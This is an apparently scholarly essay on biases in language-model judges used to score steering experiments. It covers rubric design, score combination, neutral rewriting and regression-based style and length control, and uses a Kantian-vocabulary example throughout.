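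A cue can raise an answer's score and still produce a low figure in this test. Suppose a judge rates the better answer 80 and the worse one 60, and adding jargon raises the worse one to 72. The judge still prefers the better answer, so the benchmark records no bias. In a steering experiment, where the judge rates one answer at a time, all 12 extra points would count as evidence that steering had worked.

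### Scholarly words and the judge's internal states

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such shifts directly. They had six language models answer 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks, then made favourable and unfavourable versions of each answer for seven kinds of cue. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10.

One of their rewrites comes close to a change of register, adding a few neutral, scholarly terms to an answer. In their example, the question is where a man is if he is lying on moss and looking up at trees. The original answer explains that moss and trees are typical of a forest. The scholarly version keeps the same reasoning and final answer, but the man is "situated" on the moss, and moss and trees are "taxonomically associated with a forest biome".

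On Llama 3.1 8B, the judge they studied most closely, the scholarly terms raised the average score from 5.84 to 6.01. This is equivalent to about two points on a scale from 0 to 100. The rise was about 0.3 on graduate-level science questions and on questions about common misconceptions, but only 0.02 on school maths problems. Other cues mattered more:

| Change to the answer | Average change in score (Llama 3.1 8B) |
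|---|---|
| A note that the answer has been carefully revised | +0.77 |
| Scholarly terms | +0.17 |
| A few extra explanatory phrases | +0.16 |
| An invented academic citation | +0.02 |
| Emotional wording | −0.07 |
| Marks reading "citation needed" and a note that no source supports the claims | −0.79 |
| A note that most reviewers disliked the answer | −1.56 |

For all seven judges, unfavourable cues lowered scores much more than favourable ones raised them. GPT-4.1 had the smallest average fall, at 0.36 points, and Qwen3-14B the largest, at 0.94.

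To check that the rewrites had kept the content, graduate students compared 250 original answers with versions altered in tone and another 250 with versions altered in length. They rated the differences on a five-point scale on which 3 meant equally good, and every average fell between 2.94 and 3.02. Xu and colleagues then used an equivalence test, which can show that a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance. A non-significant result on an ordinary test can't show this, because there may have been too little data to detect a difference. The margin was 0.3 points, and every comparison passed. This rules out serious damage to the answers, but the margin is wide for a study in which scholarly terms changed the judge's score by only 0.17 points on a longer scale.

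Xu and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the judge by steering it. For each pair, they recorded the judge's internal state at the last token, just before it gave a score. They estimated the direction in which each cue moved this state, using only the pairs where the cue had changed the score by at least two points. When they added this direction while the judge read an unaltered answer, the score fell as if the cue had been present. Subtracting it while the judge read an altered answer brought the score back close to its original value.

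Random vectors of the same length had at most about a tenth of the effect, so disturbance alone does not explain the result. A vector built for a different cue had less than half the effect of the matching vector, but still about three to four times that of a random one. The cues therefore seem to affect the score through partly shared directions. If so, correcting a judge's response to one cue might only partly correct its response to another.

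The steering tests covered three unfavourable cues but not the scholarly terms, so how academic vocabulary acts inside a judge is still untested. Xu and colleagues also claim only that these directions are sufficient to change the score. A judge that isn't being steered could reach the same biased score in another way.

A classifier that saw only the judge's internal states could tell answers with an unfavourable cue from unaltered ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of about 0.97 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Predicting whether the judge would lower its score was harder, and the best predictor reached 0.82 on three benchmarks it had not seen in training, compared with about 0.63 for a language model that had only the text. Finding Kantian vocabulary in a judge's internal states would therefore not prove that the vocabulary had raised the score.

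### Recognising who is speaking

When the steering target is a persona, the judge also has to know what that persona would say. *PersonaEval* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests a basic form of this ability. A model reads two turns of dialogue from a novel, a screenplay or an educational video and has to identify the second speaker. For novels and screenplays, it chooses among four described characters, and the three wrong ones have descriptions similar to the right one's. The researchers removed easy cases, including all those in which the model Qwen-max gave the right speaker a probability above 50%, which left 28,565 cases.

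The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 68.8% of the time, and GPT-4o was right 40.9% of the time. Twenty volunteers averaged 90.8% on a different set of questions, made up of 50 that DeepSeek-R1 had confidently got wrong. Those questions were hard for DeepSeek-R1 but not necessarily for people, so the 22-point gap between the volunteers and Gemini is not a like-for-like comparison.

The errors suggest that models rely heavily on a speaker's manner. In one example, Harry Potter wonders why Ron doesn't understand him, then insists that his suspicions about someone are not all in his head. The reply begins "I never said it was all in your head" and tells Harry he is becoming obsessed. The speaker is Ron, as Harry's thoughts suggest. Gemini gave Hermione 75% because the reply sounded cautious and logical, and gave Ron only 10% because its measured tone didn't match his usual style. In another,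 Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 85% confident that Ron was speaking, partly because of the casual tone, although the speaker referred to Ron's father as "Mr. Weasley".

PersonaEval presents these as case studies and describes the reliance on speaking style as a suspicion. Testing it would require changing a speaker's tone while keeping the situation the same. The models' explanations also may not reflect what determined their answers. The benchmark itself has some errors. One published example marks Tywin Lannister as the correct answer, but the accompanying analysis argues that the speaker is his son Tyrion.

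Reasoning ability helped more than familiarity with characters. DeepSeek-R1, which is trained to reason at length, scored 64.8%, compared with 43.4% for DeepSeek-V3. Doubao models did worse after further training on role-play data. A judge in a steering experiment has an easier task in one respect, because its instructions name the target persona, but it could still judge the answer by its voice.

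### How far the results apply to philosophical vocabulary

None of these five studies kept a moral argument fixed and changed only its philosophical vocabulary. Soumik lists formal and casual register among the styles the audit did not measure. The closest evidence comes from the sarcastic rewrites, the scholarly terms and the JudgeBiasBench tests of tone and terminology. The judges in all of these were released in 2025 or earlier, and current models may respond differently.

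The markdown results show that a judge can consistently reward a feature that adds nothing to the content. They don't predict how many points Kantian vocabulary would add. Sensitivity to formatting varied with the topic in Soumik's audit, and it didn't correspond to sensitivity to terminology in JudgeBiasBench.

Vocabulary could also have a larger effect here because the judge's task is different. A judge asked which answer is better should not reward bullet points in themselves, but Kantian vocabulary is a sensible clue to how Kantian an answer is. The two-point effect of scholarly terms may therefore be much too low an estimate for a Kantian score. A clear instruction to score only the reasons might reduce the effect, though, and reasoning before scoring might reveal that the welfare answer depends entirely on how much the friend will suffer.

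Deleting markdown usually leaves every claim in place, but deleting Kantian terms can remove some claims. It is therefore cleaner to add Kantian words to welfare arguments than to remove them from Kantian ones. Researchers can run this test on the judge they plan to use, with the same instruction and scoring scale as in the steering experiment. They would write welfare arguments about many different cases, write a second version of each in Kantian words, and have the judge score every answer separately. The average difference estimates how many points the vocabulary adds by itself. If it were 32 points, as in the invented example, a steering vector that raised the Kantian score by 25 points might have changed only the wording.

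## Scoring content and style with separate rubrics

If an audit shows that Kantian vocabulary alone adds 32 points to a judge's score, the easiest thing to change is the judge's rubric, the instruction that sets what earns points and what to ignore. Steering studies often use more than one rubric, but they usually pair a score for the trait with a score for coherence or fluency, which doesn't separate content from style. An answer that argues from welfare in Kantian vocabulary can do well on both scores because it is fluent, on topic and full of the right terms.

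### What a fluency score adds

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts per test setting. Their judge, GPT-4o-mini, gives each answer three scores of 0, 1 or 2, using a separate instruction for each:

- The concept score measures how clearly the answer includes the concept, regardless of grammar or logical coherence.
- The instruct score measures whether the answer is on the topic of the request, regardless of how informative it is.
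- The fluency score measures whether the text reads naturally, regardless of its relevance.

Wu and colleagues first tried a single instruction for the whole task, but the judge usually overlooked a missing concept if the answer followed the request. They added the fluency score because a steered model could otherwise score well by producing disconnected words related to the concept and the request. The judge's scoring also improved considerably when it wrote a short explanation before each score.

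None of the three scores depends on whether the answer gives reasons. The welfare answer in Kantian words could score 2 on all three, because the concept rubric includes an instruction to disregard logic.

In another test from the benchmark, Wu and colleagues compared the same judge with a classifier that only counted words. Both had to detect which of a set of labelled texts contained a concept. The judge's average AUC was 0.929 and the word counter's was 0.914. The word counter had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples and could use patterns typical of the language model that wrote them. But some test texts used a concept's typical words in another sense, which should have made word counting harder. The result shows that a method that can't follow an argument can match this benchmark's labels almost as well as the judge does, though it doesn't prove that the judge itself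 counts words.

This is not a defect for many of the benchmark's concepts, such as "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", where the goal is to use the words. It becomes a problem when researchers reuse the design for an ethical theory.

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026) give two examples of what the fluency score detects in *Sweep Less, Steer More*. They steered Gemma-2-9B toward corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction from humans, and asked whether it would accept a change that made it converse in the style of a particular book. At a dose of 2, it answered "I'm ready for a challenge!" and asked for details. The judge gave this +5 for corrigibility, on a scale from −5 to 5, and 2 out of 2 for fluency. At a dose of 10, the model said it was ready to give it a go and then kept repeating "What's gonna make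 it even better?" Fluency fell to 0, but corrigibility was still +3.

The +3 is defensible, because the broken answer begins by accepting the change. It misleads only if researchers report the corrigibility score by itself. Hundia and colleagues therefore keep a combination of layer and dose only if more than 28 of its 32 answers score at least 1 for fluency. This filter removes whole settings rather than individual answers, so up to three broken answers can remain and add to the average. It also doesn't catch answers that give no reasons. Neither of the two answers explains why a model should accept correction, yet the fluent one got the highest possible score.

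### The ends and the middle of a scale

The wording of a judge's scale can also create an apparent effect. Hundia and colleagues adapted older judge instructions that used a scale from 0 to 10, on which a neutral answer could look like the opposite of the trait. For traits with a real opposite, they changed the scale to run from −5 to 5, with 0 meant for answers that take no clear side.

One of these traits is myopia, the preference for a small reward now over a larger one later. Without steering, the model replied that it was an AI and had no use for rewards. The judge gave this neutral answer −5, the score for a long-term outlook. The steered model said it would take the smaller reward now if it had to choose, and got +5. The score rose by 10 points, but it would have risen by 5 if the neutral answer had scored 0. The judge's instruction described both ends of the scale but not the middle,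 which may explain the error.

The instruction for survival instinct has a different fault. Its opening sentence presents the score as a measure of how comfortable the answer is with being switched off, but the scale assigns −5 to comfort and +5 to resistance. In the published example the judge followed the scale, but another judge might follow the opening sentence.

The instruction for a Kantian rubric should also specify which score to give an answer that offers no Kantian reasons and which to give one that argues against them.

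### Instructions that refuse credit for words

Some researchers have rewritten their judge's instructions because the judge gave credit too easily. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) tests a theory of how a concept's presence grows with steering strength. The judge labeled each answer 1 or 0, and a single word linked to the concept was enough for a 1, even if the text made no sense.

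This permissive rule is risky at high doses. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, as the dose grows without limit, the model's probabilities for the next word come to depend only on the steering vector and not on the question. If the words the vector makes likely are related to the concept, the judge can give full marks to text that would have been the same for any question.

The problem appeared at lower doses. Their theory predicts an S-shaped curve, but when they steered Gemma 3 1B toward "evil", the share of answers labelled evil rose early, dipped and then rose again. When they read the answers, they found that many from the early rise contained only loosely related words such as "cold" and "sad". They wrote a new instruction for the judge to answer 1 only if malicious harm or cruelty was the dominant meaning. It included examples of near misses that should get 0, such as a list of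 words about sorrow, tears and roses. They report that this substantially reduced the false early peak.

Using a different judge might not have solved this, since Taimeskhanov and colleagues found in a separate check that several instruction-tuned judges produced similar curves.

The new instruction still separates answers by vocabulary, not by argument. One of its examples of evil is just a list of words, including "blood", "cruel" and "revenge". Under a Kantian version, religious or legal vocabulary that merely resembles Kant's would fail, but the welfare answer written in Kantian words would pass.

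Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, go further and tell the judge not to give credit just because the target word appears once. Their vectors steer a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank". The judge compares the steered and unsteered continuations side by side, looking for a real shift in meaning. For the opening "The government moved public reserves to the", a simple baseline vector produced "bank of the river, away from the rising flood", which uses the target word in the wrong sense. Their own vector produced "bank for safekeeping".

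On openings that already suggested the target word, their vectors averaged 1.28 out of 2 and the comparison vectors 0.43. The judge used the same instruction for both, so these averages don't show how much the ban on mere mentions changed the scores. For 87% of 200 continuations, the judge agreed with the majority of three human annotators about whether there was any shift. Agreement was lowest for abstract targets such as "belief" and "ambiguity", so judge scores for philosophical views may also be less reliable.

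The table compares the instructions. Its last column gives the kind of answer that could still score well on the target.

| Judge instruction | What earns credit | What earns none or doesn't matter | What can still pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, concept score | Clear and natural presence of the concept | Grammar and logic don't matter | Fluent text with the right words |
| Hundia and colleagues, corrigibility | Willingness to be corrected and change goals | Not specified | Broken text that begins by agreeing |
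| Taimeskhanov and colleagues, original | Any word linked to the concept | Sense doesn't matter | "Cold" or "sad" for evil |
| Taimeskhanov and colleagues, revised | Cruelty or malicious harm as the main meaning | Sadness, decorative darkness and gibberish earn none | A list of cruel words |
| Wang and colleagues | A shift in meaning toward the target word | One mention of the word earns none | Several related words without an argument |

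### Writing a content rubric and a style rubric

A rubric for Kantian content has to describe the reasons it is looking for. It isn't enough to ask for reasons that hold whatever the consequences, because a religious prohibition would also qualify. For the question about lying to a friend, the judge could look for either of two considerations. One is whether the lie could still work if everyone lied in such cases, and the other is whether it takes away the friend's chance to decide for herself. The scale might then be:

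- 0 if the case rests on something else, such as how much she will suffer.
- 50 if the answer states a Kantian reason but doesn't connect it to the facts.
- 100 if the answer applies such a reason to the facts and bases its decision on it.

Researchers should also instruct the judge to score everyday and technical wording alike and to give no credit for naming Kant, as Xu and Sun's rubric does for the theories they test. The near-miss examples should be arguments rather than word lists. Good examples to include are the welfare answer in Kantian words, scored 0, and the Kantian answer in plain words, scored 100. To test the judge, researchers need answers that don't appear in the instruction.

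Under the style rubric, the judge should score how closely the answer's vocabulary, tone and formality resemble a few sample passages, and ignore whether the argument is Kantian or even sound. A word counter trained on those passages could score vocabulary instead. Its count doesn't depend on how good the argument is, although an argument that needs technical terms will still raise it.

If the target is a particular person rather than a theory, graders also need to split content into what the person could know and what they value. A model playing Kant might write in Kant's style and reject a lie for Kantian reasons, but cite John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism*, which appeared more than fifty years after Kant's death. Separate scores for knowledge, personality and speech style would show that only the knowledge was wrong.

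### Combining the scores

Researchers often want one number for choosing a layer or dose. With a content score C and a style score S, three common ways to calculate it are:

arithmetic mean = (C + S) / 2

harmonic mean = 2CS / (C + S), or 0 if either score is 0

zero gate = 0 if C is below a fixed minimum, otherwise (C + S) / 2

The table applies them to invented scores out of 100, with a minimum of 30 for the gate.

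| Answer | Content | Style | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Zero gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare reasons, plain words | 8 | 10 | 9 | 8.9 | 0 |
| Welfare reasons, Kantian words | 20 | 80 | 50 | 32 | 0 |
| Kantian reasons, plain words | 80 | 20 | 50 | 32 | 50 |
| Some of each | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Suppose steering turns the plain welfare answer into the one in Kantian words. The arithmetic mean rises by 41 points although the reasons are the same, because the style score of 80 offsets the content score of 20. The harmonic mean penalises the imbalance but still rises by 23 points. It also treats content and style alike, so the Kantian argument in plain words scores the same 32 as the welfare argument in Kantian words. Only the gate fails an answer for missing reasons but accepts plain wording. However, its cut-off is sharp, so an answer with a content score of 29 scores 0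 and one with 30 can score 65.

Wu and colleagues combine their three scores with a harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruct + 1/fluency)

An answer with scores of 2, 2 and 0 gets an overall score of 0, although its arithmetic mean is 1.33. The rule therefore prevents broken text from getting a high score, but the welfare answer in Kantian words could still get the full 2.

The right rule for combining scores depends on which weaknesses are tolerable. Wang and colleagues compared several rules earlier in their work, when they rated word pairs on three criteria to decide which to use. Taking the lowest rating would have removed about 30% of the borderline pairs that were usable in practice, so they chose the arithmetic mean. A word pair that was weak on one criterion could still be useful, but an answer without Kantian reasons doesn't count as Kantian reasoning at all.

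Researchers should combine the content and style scores for each answer before averaging over answers. If half the answers score 100 for content and 0 for style and the other half the reverse, both averages are 50 and their harmonic mean is also 50, even though the harmonic mean for every answer is 0. The safest practice is to report content and style side by side and use a combined score only to choose settings.

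### Checking that the two scores are separate

A rubric labeled "content" may also measure style. Researchers can check for this by changing one at a time. If they rewrite an answer in a different register but keep its reasons, only the style score should change, and if they replace the reasons but keep the register, only the content score should change.

The four answers about lying to a friend can be used for both tests. The table repeats the invented scores for three of them and adds the fourth, which gives Kantian reasons in Kantian words.

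| Answer | Content score | Style score |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare reasons, plain words | 8 | 10 |
| Welfare reasons, Kantian words | 20 | 80 |
| Kantian reasons, plain words | 80 | 20 |
| Kantian reasons, Kantian words | 86 | 84 |

Changing only the words raises the content score by 12 points for the welfare argument and by 6 for the Kantian one. Changing only the reasons raises it by 72 or 66. The content score therefore depends mainly on the reasons, but vocabulary still affects it. Similarly, the style score rises by 70 or 64 points when the words change, and by 10 or 4 when only the reasons do.

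New vocabulary alone could explain a 10-point gain in this judge's content score, but probably not a 40-point gain. Before the test, researchers should set the largest leak they will accept, say 5 points, and then use an equivalence test over many cases to check that the real leak is smaller. The invented judge would probably fail this test. Human readers should also confirm that each rewrite changed only what it was meant to, because a rewrite that added a reason could make a good judge seem to fail.

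The correlation between content and style scores is also worth reporting, but its meaning depends on which answers are scored. In a set of plain welfare answers and fully Kantian ones, the correlation would be close to 1 even if both rubrics worked perfectly, because reasons and words change together. In the balanced set of four, reasons and words vary independently, so perfect scores would have a correlation of 0. The invented scores have a correlation of 0.23 because of the leaks. A real study would calculate the correlation over many moral questions and report it separately for the steered answers.

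One way to reduce the leaks is to request the scores in separate calls, as Wu and colleagues' separate instructions allow. Wang and colleagues instead ask for alignment, fluency and overall success in one reply, so the judge's first rating can influence the later ones. Separate calls prevent this halo effect, but the text's style can still influence the content score because the content judge still reads every "maxim" and "moral law".

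The other precaution is to leave the persona's name out of the instruction and describe the relevant reasons instead, which gives the judge less cause to look for Kant's vocabulary. The myopia instruction used by Hundia and colleagues, for example, describes a focus on short-term gains and never uses the word "myopic". Researchers can also remove phrases such as "as a Kantian" from the answers before the content judge sees them, and record separately that the answer named the theory. A capable judge will still recognise Kant from "universal law". To test whether hiding the name helps, researchers can score the same four kinds of answer with the name shown and with it hidden, then compare the leaks.

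## Removing style by rewriting or by regression

Experimenters can rewrite the answers to remove Kantian vocabulary before the judge scores them, rather than relying on the judge to ignore it. Or they can have the judge score the original answers, then use regression to estimate and subtract the points that style added.

### Putting every answer into plain words

To score neutral rewrites, the experimenter gives each answer to another language model, with an instruction to keep every claim and reason and replace distinctive wording with plain wording. The judge sees only the rewrites. Steered and unsteered answers should both go through the rewriter, even those that already sound plain, because rewriters also make changes that nobody requested. In the experiments of Reber and colleagues, for example, GPT-4o corrected typos without being told to. If only the steered answers went through such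 a rewriter, they would come out tidier than the others, and the judge might reward the tidiness. With N for the neutral rewrite, the gain is

content gain = J(N(steered answer)) − J(N(unsteered answer))

With the invented Kantian judge, a perfect rewriter would turn the steered answer, which scores 75, into the plain Kantian answer, which scores 48. The unsteered answer would still score 30, so the gain from steering would be 18 points instead of 45. If steering had changed only the words, both rewrites would score 30 and there would be no gain.

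In practice, rewriters sometimes remove reasons along with style. For example, the phrase "even if she never discovered the deception" makes the Kantian answer independent of how much the friend will suffer, but a rewriter may cut it as padding. This makes the answer less Kantian, so the measured gain from steering is too small.

The opposite error makes steering look more successful than it was. The welfare answer in Kantian words mentions "the maxim of deceiving her", and a rewriter familiar with Kant may try to explain the term by adding "imagine if everyone did this". The original argument didn't depend on the term, but the rewrite turns it into a Kantian reason. Even a judge that scored reasons perfectly would then give credit for it.

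Rewriting can also bias the comparison between steered and unsteered answers. Habits that appear in every rewrite, such as tidy paragraphs, mostly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. Phrases that survive rewriting, such as "moral law", don't cancel because they usually come from the steered answers. When strong steering breaks the text, a rewriter that repairs the sentences can produce an argument the steered model never gave, so coherence should be scored on the original answer.

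Experimenters can test a rewriter on answers whose reasons they already know. After rewriting, the two welfare answers about lying to a friend should receive the same content score, and so should the two Kantian ones. Human readers can check that the rewriter hasn't added or removed any reasons. It also helps to hide from the rewriter which answers come from the steered model and which theory is the target, since that information could lead it to add the theory's arguments.

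Once those checks rule out reasons added by the rewriter, a gain that remains after rewriting is good evidence that the stated reasons changed. If the gain disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because the rewriter may have removed the reasons along with the wording.

### Judging a list of reasons

Instead of rewriting the prose, a model can extract an answer's claims and give the judge only the list. For the welfare answer in Kantian words, the list might be:

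- Decision: tell the friend the truth, gently.
- Reason: she will probably discover the lie, suffer twice and stop trusting your comfort.
- Reason: the lie causes more suffering than it prevents.
- Claim without a reason: duty and the moral law forbid the lie.

The last entry has its own heading so that the claim stays on record and the judge can be told to give it no credit. If the extractor listed it among the reasons, the judge could reward its Kantian terms. If the extractor left it out, the list would omit a claim the answer makes.

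A list of reasons removes tone and most differences in length more thoroughly than a rewrite does, but it hides how the reasons fit together. If an answer mentions universal law in passing and then decides the case on suffering, a bare list would give the Kantian reason and the welfare reason equal weight. The extractor should therefore record whether the decision depends on each reason. This gives the extractor part of the judge's work, and it may have the same bias toward Kantian words. Requiring it to quote the sentence behind each entry lets human readers check the list.

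### Why one rewrite misleads and a second can help

Reber and colleagues' method, RATE, uses rewriting to measure how much one attribute of a text affects a score. The obvious procedure is to remove the attribute and compare the original with the rewrite. But if the rewriter also fixes typos, that comparison includes the effect of the typos. RATE therefore compares two texts that have both been through the rewriter:

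1. Take an answer y that has the attribute.
2. Have a model remove the attribute and change nothing else, which gives y′.
3. Have the model put the attribute back into y′, which gives y″.
4. Calculate R(y″) − R(y′), where R is the score, and average the result over many answers.

For an answer that starts without the attribute, step 2 adds it, step 3 removes it, and the difference is R(y′) − R(y″).

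Whether a film review starts with a vowel should not affect its score, so Reber and colleagues used this attribute to test the method. They added typos only to reviews that started with a vowel. One of these began "It wsa great to see smoe of", and a reward model scored its three versions as follows.

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
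| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

One rewrite gives −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, which wrongly suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. Two rewrites give −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0, because neither text has typos. Adding more typos moved both the single-rewrite estimate and a plain comparison of average scores further from zero, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

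They ran a second test with a sentiment classifier, whose output should depend on how positive a review is and not on its length. They sampled 9,374 reviews so that the positive ones were increasingly likely to be long. As this link strengthened, the plain comparison of averages changed greatly, the single-rewrite estimate stayed near zero but drifted downward, and the RATE estimate did not change.

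The side effects cancel only if the rewriter makes the same kinds of change in both directions. Even then, the texts being compared may differ in meaning from the original. In another of the published examples, a reviewer's "My girlfriend" became "An ex-girlfriend" and then "My ex-girlfriend". The second rewrite restored the initial "M" but kept the "ex-". The rewards hardly changed (−5.2 and −5.1), but a similar slip in a moral argument could replace one reason with another.

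An experimenter could measure how many points Kantian vocabulary adds by rewriting a steered answer in plain words, rewriting that version in Kantian words, and comparing the scores of the two rewrites. Suppose the original answer gives welfare reasons in Kantian words and scores 62. The plain rewrite accidentally adds a Kantian reason, "she deserves to know", which is worth 6 points, so it scores 36 instead of 30. Subtracting its score from the original's gives 62 − 36 = 26, which is too low. If the second rewrite keeps the added reason, it scores 68, and 68 − 36 gives the correct 32.

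But a model told to write like a Kantian is more likely to argue like one. If the second rewrite also adds an argument from universal law and scores 75, the estimate rises to 39, which wrongly attributes 7 points from the argument to vocabulary. RATE's proof requires that the rewriter's unintended changes not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Rewrites that change philosophical register will probably violate that condition more often than rewrites that change a film review's first letter.

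Reber and colleagues say that judging whether a rewrite is good enough remains subjective, and they recommend reading samples. They also compare the scores of the original and twice-rewritten texts. Perfect rewriting would leave the distribution of scores unchanged, but the distribution changed for a set of assistant dialogues, which showed that the rewriter had altered more than sentiment. Cost is a smaller obstacle, since rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60.

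### Subtracting the effect of length

Regression leaves the text alone and adjusts the scores. An early and influential example corrects AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The judge favoured longer answers, so developers could raise a model's win rate by making it wordier. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what the win rate would be if both models' answers had the same length. For a model m, a baseline b and an instruction x, they fit

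P(judge prefers m) = logistic[(θm − θb) + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + (ψm − ψb)γx]

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. The first term represents the difference between the models, the second the effect of length, and the third how hard the instruction is for the baseline. The tanh function flattens out, so each extra word matters less as the gap in length grows. After fitting the equation, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the resulting probabilities.

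In an invented example, suppose the model term is −0.5, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then tanh(1) = 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.26), or 56%. Without the length term, it is logistic(−0.5), or 38%.

The correction made the 2024 leaderboard much harder to manipulate. GPT-4 Turbo's original win rate against its own standard answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on whether the prompt asked for concise or detailed answers. The correction narrowed that range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. An older GPT-4 model with short answers rose 20 places, and several open models with long answers fell eight. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on human votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

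The corrected win rates still depended somewhat on length. Claude 2.1's was 18.2% with the concise prompt and 30.3% with the detailed one. Part of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, since a model told to be brief can leave out useful information. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) also moved one small model's corrected win rate between 23% and 29% just by changing the requested length.

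### Style control on the Arena leaderboard

On Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site ranks models with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each one a strength β and predicts the winner from the difference. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four measures of style:

P(A beats B) = logistic[(βA − βB) + γ1z1 + γ2z2 + γ3z3 + γ4z4]

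The measures are the answer's length in tokens and its numbers of markdown headers, bold passages and lists. For each measure, z is the difference between the two answers' values divided by their sum, and LMSYS then normalises the result. Before normalisation, 520 tokens against 500 gives 0.02, while 40 against 20 gives 0.33, so 20 extra tokens count for more when the answers are short.

Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111. Answers with more lists tend to be longer, so the list coefficient picked up part of the effect of length. An unmeasured style feature can distort the other coefficients in the same way, including those for the models' strengths.

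The rankings therefore depended on which features LMSYS counted.

| Model | Original rank | Length controlled | Markdown controlled | Both controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The project later became the company LMArena, now called Arena, which still uses this approach. Arena's *FAQ* describes the ranking as a Bradley-Terry model with additional features for style control, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without the adjustment. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the company made the ranking without style control the default for search in August 2025, because style affected those votes differently from votes on ordinary chat. In May 2026 it added terms to the same equation for two biases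 unrelated to style, one towards the model on the left of the screen and the other towards a model from the same organisation as the one that wrote the earlier turns of the conversation.

In 2025 Arena also tried to control for tone by adding an emoji count and a five-step sentiment rating, from very negative to very positive. Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the rankings, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. Unlike a count of bullet points, the sentiment rating comes from a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is instructed to classify only the tone and ignore how positive the subject matter is. Controlling for tone this way therefore relies on a model to separate style from content.

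None of these features measures philosophical vocabulary. The plain welfare answer about lying to a friend has 42 words and its Kantian counterpart has 61, and neither contains any markdown. A length correction would remove some of the 32 points that the Kantian wording adds, but only because the Kantian phrases happen to be longer.

### When no comparable answers exist

An experimenter could instead count Kantian terms directly. For a judge's ratings, a simple version would be

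score = a + b·T + c·K

Here T is 1 for a steered answer and 0 for an unsteered one, K is the number of Kantian terms, and b is meant to be the gain that vocabulary doesn't explain. Estimating b reliably requires steered and unsteered answers with similar values of K, a condition statisticians call overlap. Successful steering tends to eliminate this overlap.

Suppose the unsteered answers contain no Kantian terms and average 30 points, while the steered ones contain four to eight terms, six on average, and average 75 points. Only the steered answers vary in vocabulary, so the estimate of c comes entirely from them. If answers with one more term score 5 points higher, the regression attributes 6 × 5 = 30 points to vocabulary and leaves b at 15. But the judge might instead add a flat 30 points for any Kantian vocabulary, regardless of the number of terms. The steered answers would then show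 no relationship between K and the score, so c would be 0 and b would be 45. The regression would wrongly attribute the 30 points added by vocabulary to content.

Dubois and colleagues showed how badly such extrapolation can fail. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-corrected rate was 25.9%, because the regression attributed the failures to shortness and predicted far better results at normal length.

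They reduced this to 12.2% with a penalty that keeps the length coefficient small, so the regression attributes poor results to the model's own term first. The penalty is a sensible guard against developers who shorten answers to exploit the correction. But in the steering regression, a similar penalty on c would shift points from vocabulary to b and make steering look more successful.

Comparing answers only within groups of similar style doesn't solve the problem either, because some groups will contain few answers or none. One such method calculates the win rate separately for answers longer and shorter than the baseline's and averages the two. In the same test, truncation raised this average by 40.8 percentage points.

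The better solution is to create the missing answers by prompting the unsteered model to give welfare arguments in Kantian language and Kantian arguments in plain language, then include both in the regression. Lower steering doses may also produce answers with only one or two Kantian terms, though their arguments may be less Kantian too. Rewriting answers in a neutral style produces comparable texts that the experimenter can read, whereas the regression only predicts what scores such texts would have received.

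### When the words carry the reasons

Even with enough overlap, regression can remove real gains from steering, an error called over-adjustment. In the example above, c could be 5 even if the judge ignored vocabulary. This could happen if the steered answers with more Kantian terms also developed their arguments further, and each extra term came with a step of reasoning worth 5 points. The regression would still subtract 30 of the 45 points, although the judge gave those 30 points for reasoning.

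LMSYS acknowledges a similar risk with length, since an answer that works through a problem step by step may be both longer and better. Reber and colleagues' results suggest that the risk is real. Length seemed to matter much more when they compared the average rewards of long and short answers than when they used RATE, and they suggest that the length bias reported in reward models may be mainly an artefact of comparing averages. They studied reward models rather than human votes, and comparing averages is cruder than LMSYS's regression. Still, if long answers score well partly for reasons other than length, subtracting everything associated with length removes too much.

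Arena's data on tone include a clearer example of style being part of the content. Very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, and Arena suggests this is because users sometimes ask a chatbot to insult them. For a request like "Roast me", the harsh tone is part of the task, so correcting for tone would take away credit the answer deserved.

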